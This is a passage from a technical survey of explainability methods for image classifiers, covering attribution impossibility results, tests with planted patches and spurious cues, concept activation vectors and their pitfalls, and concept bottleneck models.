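A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering g₁ gives 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the scores has values that add up to exactly 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients,

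specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on such scores, however clever, can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must at least sometimes lie outside the small range of values that the user is interested in. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is not already nearly black. Second, for any behaviour near the input, the set of possible models must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent all such functions if the local behaviour is also piecewise linear.

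The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same attribution score. In this example, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the input can change by up to 0.2 in either direction. Both models follow straight lines between the values in this table.

| Value of x | 0 (baseline) | 0.8 | 1 (input) | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Falling model | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

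Each model's output is 1 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so a complete method gives x a score of 0 for both models. A user who answers "falling" with probability p on seeing a score of 0 will therefore do so for both. The user's specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

One can give either model any other score, without changing its behaviour near the input, by changing the slopes of its lines outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. So two models can also behave identically around the input and get very different scores. With many features, linearity allows the same construction for one feature without involving the others.

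Bilodeau and colleagues argue that, whichever behaviour the user asks about, infinitely many pairs of models share a score but differ in that behaviour. This is their answer to the objection that some different models were bound to share a score, because a single number always leaves something out. A better objection is that the theorem is about the worst case, since its guarantee has to cover every model in the set, including ones that training would never produce.

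### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables on subjects such as the origin of wines, credit applications and the age of abalones. The other three, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, were collections of small images. For 20 examples per network, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, ran the network on 20 shifted copies, and recorded how the output changed. They then checked how well the attribution scores would have predicted these changes.

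In one task, the user had to work out whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which matters to a rejected loan applicant, for instance. In the other, the user had to decide whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature, as it would be to a watermark the network relied on.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. On the images, all five methods performed about as well as random guessing.

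The result for pictures is weaker evidence against attribution maps than it seems, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten of them, while people read a map by regions. Shifting one pixel by a tenth of its range probably has little effect on the output, and a score that fails to predict that effect might still predict what happens if someone covers the grebe's head. The theorem also applies to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how often scores for large groups fail in trained networks as badly as the theorem allows.

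### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because all these methods recover their behaviour exactly. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it responds to small changes near the input just as it does between the baseline and the input.

The plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any chosen precision, there is a range small enough for a gradient-based rule to reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even within that range because their scores depend on the distant baseline. However, the range may be much smaller than any change a user cares about.

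Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the user wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a feature. With n runs at randomly chosen values, the specificity is 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the largest change to the feature, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, then each run has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the effect, and five runs give a sensitivity of about 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, a sensitivity of over 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

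Users of attribution methods seldom specify this precisely what they want to predict. Once they do, they can often test it directly, and the attribution map is then mainly useful for choosing what to test first.

### Robustness against recourse

LIME and SmoothGrad are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, but a different result does. Designers often want an attribution method to be sensitive to recourse, meaning that its scores point to a limited change that would alter the decision, and robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that, in general, no attribution method can be both.

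Suppose a program approves applicants whose number x is at most −1 or at least 1, and applicants can change their number by no more than 1. Someone at 0.1 can succeed only by raising it, and someone at −0.1 only by lowering it. To give useful advice, an attribution score must be positive for the first applicant and negative for the second, however close to 0 the two are, so it has to jump. A robust score would change gradually and pass through zero somewhere between them, and an applicant at that point would get no direction.

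Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. As one solution, they discuss returning several attributions at once, such as "up" and "down" for the applicant at 0, but this loses the convenience of a single map.

### Correlated features

Some disagreements between scores begin in training. Lenders' data often include both annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which correlate strongly. A model can rely on either with about the same accuracy, and the random numbers at the start of training may determine which it uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They use "complete" in a different sense, to mean that the ranking puts every feature in order and allows no ties.

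Retraining can produce two equally good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The only consistent option is to leave the two features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

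In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable feature rankings. Averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent, but it produced ties between features that carry the same information.

Their result concerns the importance of features over a whole dataset, and their main experiments use tabular data. Neighbouring pixels also correlate strongly, so maps from retrained image classifiers may well vary for the same reason. Unlike a score with the wrong sign, each ranking may describe its own model correctly. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that cites income as the main reason for refusing a loan. Retraining the same type of model on the same data could have produced a different reason.

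### Planted evidence

None of these proofs shows how maps perform on the mistakes developers hope to find. To measure this, researchers can deliberately teach a network a false rule, so that they know the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, gave an ImageNet classifier extra training in which one picture in 3,000 had a small patch and a false label. Afterwards, a smiley-face patch made the network label 95.8 per cent of pictures "bullfrog", and a clownfish patch made it label 93.3 per cent "albatross". In such a picture the patch causes the label, so a faithful map should mark the patch.

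Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods from a standard software library on images with patches, and measured how well each method's attribution map correlated with the area the patch covered. Most methods did not clearly outperform an edge detector.

However, the outcome depends on the measure. An earlier analysis used the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the map and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. By this measure, most methods usually scored better than the edge detector, but all except one almost always scored worse than a blank, all-zero map.

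The caveat to that comparison was that a map can alert a person to the patch without matching it exactly. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8 per cent of a picture of 224 by 224, so a blank map has an average error of only about 0.08. A map that gave 1 to the whole patch and 0.1 to everything else would have a higher error, about 0.09, even though it would show any viewer where the patch is and correlate perfectly with the mask. Still, a blank map is easy to beat, since marking a single pixel of the patch and nothing else would give a lower error.

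The comparison with the edge detector is therefore the more informative of the two. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted rules unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They also say it is unclear how much failure on their test counts against a method. Their test gave the maps an advantage, because every picture already contained the patch. Methods that generate suspicious patterns from scratch do not need such pictures, but even the best of these helped fewer than half of the participants pick the planted feature from eight options.

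### Cues that nobody is looking for

A developer who does not know about a false cue has no reason to choose pictures that contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using x-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They classed a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as normal if it moved less than 10 per cent.

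When the pictures contained the tag, the maps marked it, but they also marked it for normal networks. The table shows, for dogs, how similar each method's maps were to an ideal map that marks only the tag. By the researchers' rule of thumb, values above 0.75 indicate high similarity.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
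| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that did not use it. On the hand x-rays the methods separated the networks more clearly, with values of 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

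On pictures without the tag, the maps gave no sign that the network would react to the tag. The maps did differ between the two networks, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But a developer usually has one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on a false cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which tests a network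 for a concept chosen in advance.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the maps might contain more information than people notice. They planted several cues in small pictures of shapes such as hearts and ovals, and for each cue trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another program to tell the two groups apart by their maps. On networks not used in its training, the program was right about 80 per cent of the time for a small square in the corner, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the stripe, it was right 90 per cent of the time even on pictures of the affected class that did not contain the stripe.

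This is good evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned. It is less useful to a developer, because training such a program would require many networks with the same fault and as many without it, and anyone who could supply them would already know about the fault. Cardozo and colleagues describe the information as often imperceptible to people and recommend research on ways to extract it.

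### When maps do expose a shortcut

Attribution maps have nevertheless exposed real faults. LIME helped students see that a wolf classifier relied on snow, and Grad-CAM revealed that a network used faces and hair to distinguish doctors from nurses. Yona and Greenfeld's maps correctly highlighted the espresso beside the baboon. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attribution has helped people find bugs in language models by guiding small changes to a text until the model made a mistake.

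In the successful cases with pictures, the cue was visible, occupied a definite place and appeared in the pictures people examined. The viewers also knew enough about the subject to see that snow or hair should not decide the label. Consistent with this, Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspicion by using pictures that contain the suspected cue and drawing the map for the class it is supposed to favour.

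Attribution maps can highlight a hospital tag that the network ignores, so a highlighted tag calls for a further check. A developer can paste the tag onto other x-rays and count how many change class. Adebayo and colleagues used this count to distinguish networks that relied on the tag from networks that ignored it. Adding the tag changed the class of over 85 per cent of x-rays for the first kind and under 10 per cent for the second, yet the maps of both kinds could highlight the tag.

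## Testing a trained network for concepts chosen by people

A developer can paste a hospital tag onto an x-ray and see whether the network's prediction changes, but it is much harder to put stripes on a horse or take the curl out of someone's hair. For concepts that are hard to edit, researchers usually choose a concept, gather pictures labelled with it, and search the network's activations for something that responds to it. These pictures are called the probe dataset, and they often don't come from the network's training data.

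### Matching units to labelled regions

The simplest thing to examine is a single unit, such as one filter of a convolutional layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined five collections of labelled pictures into a probe dataset named Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the pictures. The places above that level form the unit's region, which they compared with the labelled region of every concept:

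overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their overlap, taken over the whole dataset, is more than 0.04. The unit is named after the concept it matches best. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8 per cent of their area. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the names fitted. Among units whose role people could agree on, raters accepted 71 per cent of the names in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, compared with 91 per cent of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

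Researchers also tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which replaced each of its 256 units with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information and a later layer can undo it, so the network can classify exactly as before. Yet the rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer concepts. Single units therefore match named concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures do, but a network does not need such units to classify well.

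Network Dissection does not use the network's output, so a unit named "lamp" may have no influence on any label. The method can also miss a concept that the network represents across several units.

### From example pictures to a concept vector

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, addresses both problems. It looks for a direction in the activation of a whole layer, then measures how the class's logit changes along that direction. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user takes these steps:

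1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures for comparison. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activation h(x) of each picture x at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the striped pictures from the others. Its boundary is flat, and the direction perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector v.
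4. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v, where g maps the activation to the zebra logit. This is the rate at which the logit would change if the activation moved slightly along v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, the value expected from a random direction.

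The last step is necessary because any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it removed some misleading results, such as a high score for dots in zebras.

Suppose a layer has only two units, the concept vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Directional derivative |
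|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 3/4. The score does not depend on the size of the derivatives. If the last gradient were (0, 0.02), its derivative would fall from 1.6 to 0.016 and the average of the four from 0.55 to about 0.15, but the score would still be 3/4. A concept with a derivative of 0.001 for every picture would score 1 and rank above stripes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could include size, but they chose the share of positive derivatives because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

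To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim et al. wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture and less on the caption as the captions became less reliable.

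TCAV also gave a plausible explanation for a real error. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. A doctor who saw this wanted the model to give the aneurysms less weight for that grade.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, which is one reason other methods search for concepts without using labels. Researchers have also used concept vectors to build classifiers that predict classes from concept scores.

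### Decodable, sensitive and used

A person who says that a network "relies on stripes" may have evidence for any of three claims:

- **Stripes are decodable.** A simple classifier can tell from the activation whether a picture shows stripes.
- **The output is sensitive to the stripes vector.** Moving the activation slightly along the vector changes the logit.
- **The network uses stripes.** The output would change if the stripes in the picture changed and everything else stayed the same.

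Fitting the linear classifier tests whether the concept can be decoded from the network's activations. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) uses this classifier's accuracy to measure how far the network has encoded the concept. The directional derivative tests how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in the activations along the concept's direction. Neither test changes the concept in a picture, so neither shows that the network uses it.

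Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, used a skin-cancer classifier to show that a concept can be decodable from a network that does not use it. They edited some pictures to look as if they had been taken through a microscope lens. This artefact was absent from the training data, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They then probed the network with sets of pictures in which the artefact appeared mainly with melanoma. As the correlation between the two rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artefact's share of the importance scores from linear classifiers rose to as much as 12 per cent. A likely reason is that the network's last layers carry a strong signal for melanoma. If the artefact nearly always accompanies melanoma in the probe dataset, a linear classifier can "detect" the artefact by detecting melanoma.

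A concept vector can pick up the same kind of correlation, and the output can then be sensitive to the vector even though the network ignores the concept. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar, but the TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, the maximum.

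A layer with two units shows how this can happen. The first unit is 1 for a vertical bar and 0 for a horizontal one, and the second is 1 for green and 0 for red. The logit for "vertical" depends only on the first unit, so its gradient is always (1, 0). A simple concept vector is the average activation of pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. Nine tenths of the green bars and one tenth of the red bars are vertical, so their averages are (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 0). The difference is (0.8, 1), or about (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to length 1. The derivative of the logit along this vector is therefore 0.62 for every picture, and the score is 1. But painting a bar green changes only the second unit, which has no effect on the logit.

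If each orientation had equal numbers of each colour, the vector would be (0, 1) and the derivative would be zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of probe pictures, and few natural concepts are as easy to isolate as the caption in Kim and colleagues' test. Their pictures for the caption concept had scrambled pixels everywhere except in the caption, so the vector could not pick up the appearance of a cab.

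### Changing the concept itself

Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring use directly. Their causal concept effect is

effect of C = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where f(x) is the network's output, E is the average over pictures, and "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent while leaving everything else as it was. This differs from comparing existing pictures with and without the concept, because those may differ in other ways too.

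For the bars, Goyal and colleagues could calculate the effect exactly by recolouring each one. They also estimated it with a generative model, a network that produces pairs of pictures meant to differ only in the concept. The table gives results for networks trained on four versions of the data.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Estimate from the generative model | TCAV score |
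|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The last two columns measure different things, so a TCAV score of 1.00 beside an effect of 0.58 is not necessarily an error. The top row is a more serious problem because a user would take its score of 0.76 to mean that colour matters.

Photographs are harder to edit than coloured bars. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generative model can learn the same correlations as the classifier, and may add cars when it is supposed to add bicycles. When they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, one version of their estimate was 0.65, close to the true effect of 0.69, but another was only 0.35. They therefore recommend checking the generative model on a concept that should have no effect, though a model that passes may still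 give wrong estimates for other concepts.

The definition also has limits. Some concepts exclude one another, so it is impossible to change one without changing others. The effect is also an average, so a concept that raises the output by 0.3 for half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half has an effect of zero, even though the network uses it for every picture.

### Tangled concepts and disagreeing layers

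Besides correlated examples, similarity between concepts can make a concept vector capture more than the concept it is named for. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have vectors that point in similar directions. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO examples included suits and ties. They suggest training the linear classifier on one concept against another, such as stripes against dots, so that the vector captures what distinguishes them, but this helps only with concepts the user thinks to compare.

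*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) summarises two further problems found by Nicolson and colleagues. The vector for a concept can depend on where in the picture the concept appears, and vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers. A user who tests several layers may therefore find that a concept matters in one but not in the next.

Some of this disagreement may be real, because a network can encode information early and discard it later. Rane and colleagues' skin-cancer classifier encoded the microscope artefact in its early layers, only because it was visible in the pictures, and filtered it out before the output. A classifier that had learned to use the artefact carried it through to the logits.

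The ICON method tries to address both tangled concepts and inconsistent results across layers. It considers all the named concepts and the outcome at once, and calculates what share of a layer's variance each explains. Where several could explain the same variance, it assigns that variance to the strongest contributor. It reports the rest as unexplained, so the shares always add up to one and users can compare them across layers. A large unexplained share may mean that the list lacks an important concept.

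On simulated pictures with known answers, ICON's error in the layer just before the logit was 0.22, where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods had an error of 0.39. For the skin-cancer classifier trained without the microscope artefact, ICON estimated the artefact's importance at below 1 per cent in the last two layers. When Rane and colleagues trained new classifiers with the artefact in up to 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures, its estimated importance at the logits rose to 43 per cent.

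ICON is a substantial improvement on testing concepts one by one. But it analyses existing pictures without altering them, and its rule of giving shared variance to the strongest contributor could be wrong in a particular case. A developer who finds a suspicious concept this way should still try changing it in the pictures to see whether the network's output changes.

### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

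TCAV also assumes that a flat boundary can separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because training a network to separate classes does not require it to separate concepts in the same way. Their example is a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the activations for these four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners. A straight line can then separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

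To fix this, they replace the vector with a region, which can have a curved boundary or consist of several separate clusters. Classifiers based on such regions recognised concepts in new pictures much more accurately than linear classifiers, especially in the network's later layers.

They then scored each class by the share of its pictures that fell inside the region, and compared these scores with the share in which people had marked the concept. On bird photographs the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.52 for TCAV, which mistakenly associated American crows with yellow wings.

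That comparison favours regions for a reason unrelated to how the network classifies images. Counting the pictures inside a region estimates how common a concept is in a class, which is what the human labels record. The count does not involve the logit, so a network whose output did not depend on wing colour could get the same score. TCAV's result for yellow wings means that moving along a vector would raise the crow output. The vector may be a poor one, but the rarity of yellow crows does not show that the network is insensitive to it. Regions are a better test of whether a concept is decodable, but they do not show whether the network uses it.

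### Scores that vary between runs

TCAV can give different scores for the same network and the same striped pictures if the random comparison pictures change between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau say that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures. Their experiments with pictures, tables and text agreed with this.

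The TCAV score often did not stabilize in the same way. If a picture's true derivative is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign, which switches the picture's contribution to the score between 0 and 1. Adding random pictures makes the vector vary less, but when the true derivative is exactly zero, the estimate can still be positive or negative. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. For a stable vector, they instead recommend one large run that computes the vector as the difference between averages, which earlier work found to be about 46 times faster than the usual linear classifier.

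Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to split the pictures. Smaller runs produce noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. They prefer to use all the pictures for one vector and to replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

score = average over pictures of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is how much the derivative S(x) typically varies when the example pictures change, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.4 for all four zebra pictures in the earlier example, their votes are 0.93, 0.69, 0.31 and almost 1, and the score is 0.73. A derivative that moves from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the vote from 0.49 to 0.51 instead of from 0 to 1. Under the statistical assumptions of Schnoor and colleagues, a flatter version of the curve matches the average score of the split runs with about a third less variance.

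The gradual vote depends on the size of the derivative only relative to the noise. With enough example pictures, τ becomes very small, so even a derivative of 0.001 gets a vote close to 1. The score then shows how certain the direction of an effect is rather than its size. If the true derivative is exactly zero, the vote in the formula above is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many pictures the user adds. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the yes-or-no vote, so the instability is smaller but does not disappear.

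Averaging and smoothing don't correct a vector that represents something other than the intended concept. With Goyal and colleagues' bars, a perfectly stable score could still indicate that colour matters to a network that ignores it.

### Tampering with the examples

A few dozen pictures define the concept, so someone who alters them can change the explanation without changing the network. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) took 40 pictures of stripes and changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They chose the changes to move the network's activations towards the average for unrelated pictures. Afterwards, stripes no longer appeared important for classifying zebras.

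The attack can also make an unrelated concept appear important. When Brown and Kvinge moved pictures of corgis towards the activations of honeycomb textures, corgis appeared important for the class "honeycomb". They used a version of TCAV that averages the size of the derivatives, so taking size into account does not prevent the attack. Changes they computed on one network also hid the importance of stripes in two others with different designs.

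The strength of the effect depended on the class, the concept and the layer. For green snakes, altered pictures of scales lowered the score only slightly in one layer but much more in another. An attacker also needs access to the example pictures, so the risk is greatest when an auditor accepts them from the company under audit or downloads them from a public collection.

### Different pictures, different explanations

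Probe datasets can also produce conflicting explanations when nobody has manipulated them. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two common sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different names to about half of the 123 units they compared (60 by the count in the main text, 69 in the appendix). It labelled one unit a pool table detector when using ADE20k and a horse detector when using Pascal.

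They also computed concept vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of only about 0.08, although each predicted the concept well within its own dataset. A simple method that explains each class with a weighted list of concepts also gave different results depending on the dataset. Its main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other.

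The likely cause is that the datasets contain different scenes. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k pictures, and many of Pascal's bedroom pictures show mainly a person or animal on a bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but say that few datasets have the necessary labels.

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates its examples, which includes adjusting for unrelated noise. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a 2025 method by Pahde and colleagues that instead looks for the direction that best tracks the strength of the concept. This should make vectors more precise, but it doesn't add scenes that a dataset lacks.

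### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues' second finding is that the concepts were harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain, which casts doubt on the assumption that a network recognises simple concepts first and combines them into a class. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the concepts and measured their normalised average precision, which allows for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in Broden and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.

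The explanation of "bathroom", for instance, consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. The score was 43.3 per cent for bathrooms, 39.9 per cent for toilets and less than 20 per cent for each of the others. A network that recognises a bathroom more reliably than any of the things in it probably does not identify the room by first identifying those things.

The comparison somewhat favors the scene classifier, which learned from a far larger dataset, while some of the concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. Several weak signals can also add up to a strong one, so a network could in principle use a poor toilet detector and a poor shower detector together. The result is therefore a reason to doubt such explanations, not proof that they are false. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

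### How many concepts people can handle

The third finding is about the length of explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people and asked 100 of them to mark which listed concepts appeared in a picture, then use the explanations to guess which of four scenes the model had predicted. The other 25 made the same guess after seeing example pictures from each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses of the model's output |
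|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For concept explanations, the last column is based on the scene that scored highest given the concepts people had marked. Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but made little difference to the guesses. Even the shortest list was barely better than the example pictures, which took less time.

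Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how many of the model's predictions each explanation accounted for. Most (82 per cent) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit of 32. This limit is based more on preference than on performance, because no participant had to work with more than 32 concepts. The participants were online workers with little knowledge of machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

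## Models built to decide through named concepts

A developer who finds a concept in a trained network still has to show that the network uses it. Koh and colleagues avoid this step by building the concepts into the model. Their concept bottleneck model computes a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes the label from those scores alone. Most problems with these models arise because the design does not ensure that each score tracks the concept it is named after.

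### Two stages and three training losses

The concept predictor, g, maps a picture x to a list of concept scores, and the head, f, maps those scores to a prediction, f(g(x)). To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. Only the training pictures need labels, both for the class and for every concept.

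Let c be the true concepts of a training picture, y its true class, L_C the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the class. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

1. Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor minimises the sum of L_C(g(x), c) over the training pictures, and the head minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y).
2. Sequential training fits the concept predictor in the same way, then fits the head to its scores by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
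3. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

λ sets how much concept errors count in joint training. When it is close to 0, the joint model is almost an ordinary network, and when it is very large, the model approaches the sequential one. An independently trained head learns only from true concepts but receives imperfect scores after training. In sequential and joint training, the head learns from the scores, which helps it compensate for their errors but also lets it use any other information they contain.

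Koh and colleagues trained such models on the CUB bird photographs, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and on 36,369 knee x-rays. The x-ray model first predicts ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, then predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The table's x-ray column gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

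| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Birds given the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On the birds, joint training recovered much of the accuracy that the other two methods lost.

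The concept scores were also more accurate than those a linear classifier could extract from a standard network after training. For birds, about 3 per cent were wrong, compared with 9 per cent for the linear classifier. However, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so a model could do very well by recognising the species and then reporting its typical attributes, the reverse of the intended order.

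### Correcting a concept

Since the label depends only on the scores, a user can change a score and see how this affects the label. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can set its score to "absent", and the head computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and they simulated it by replacing predicted concepts with the concept labels in the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

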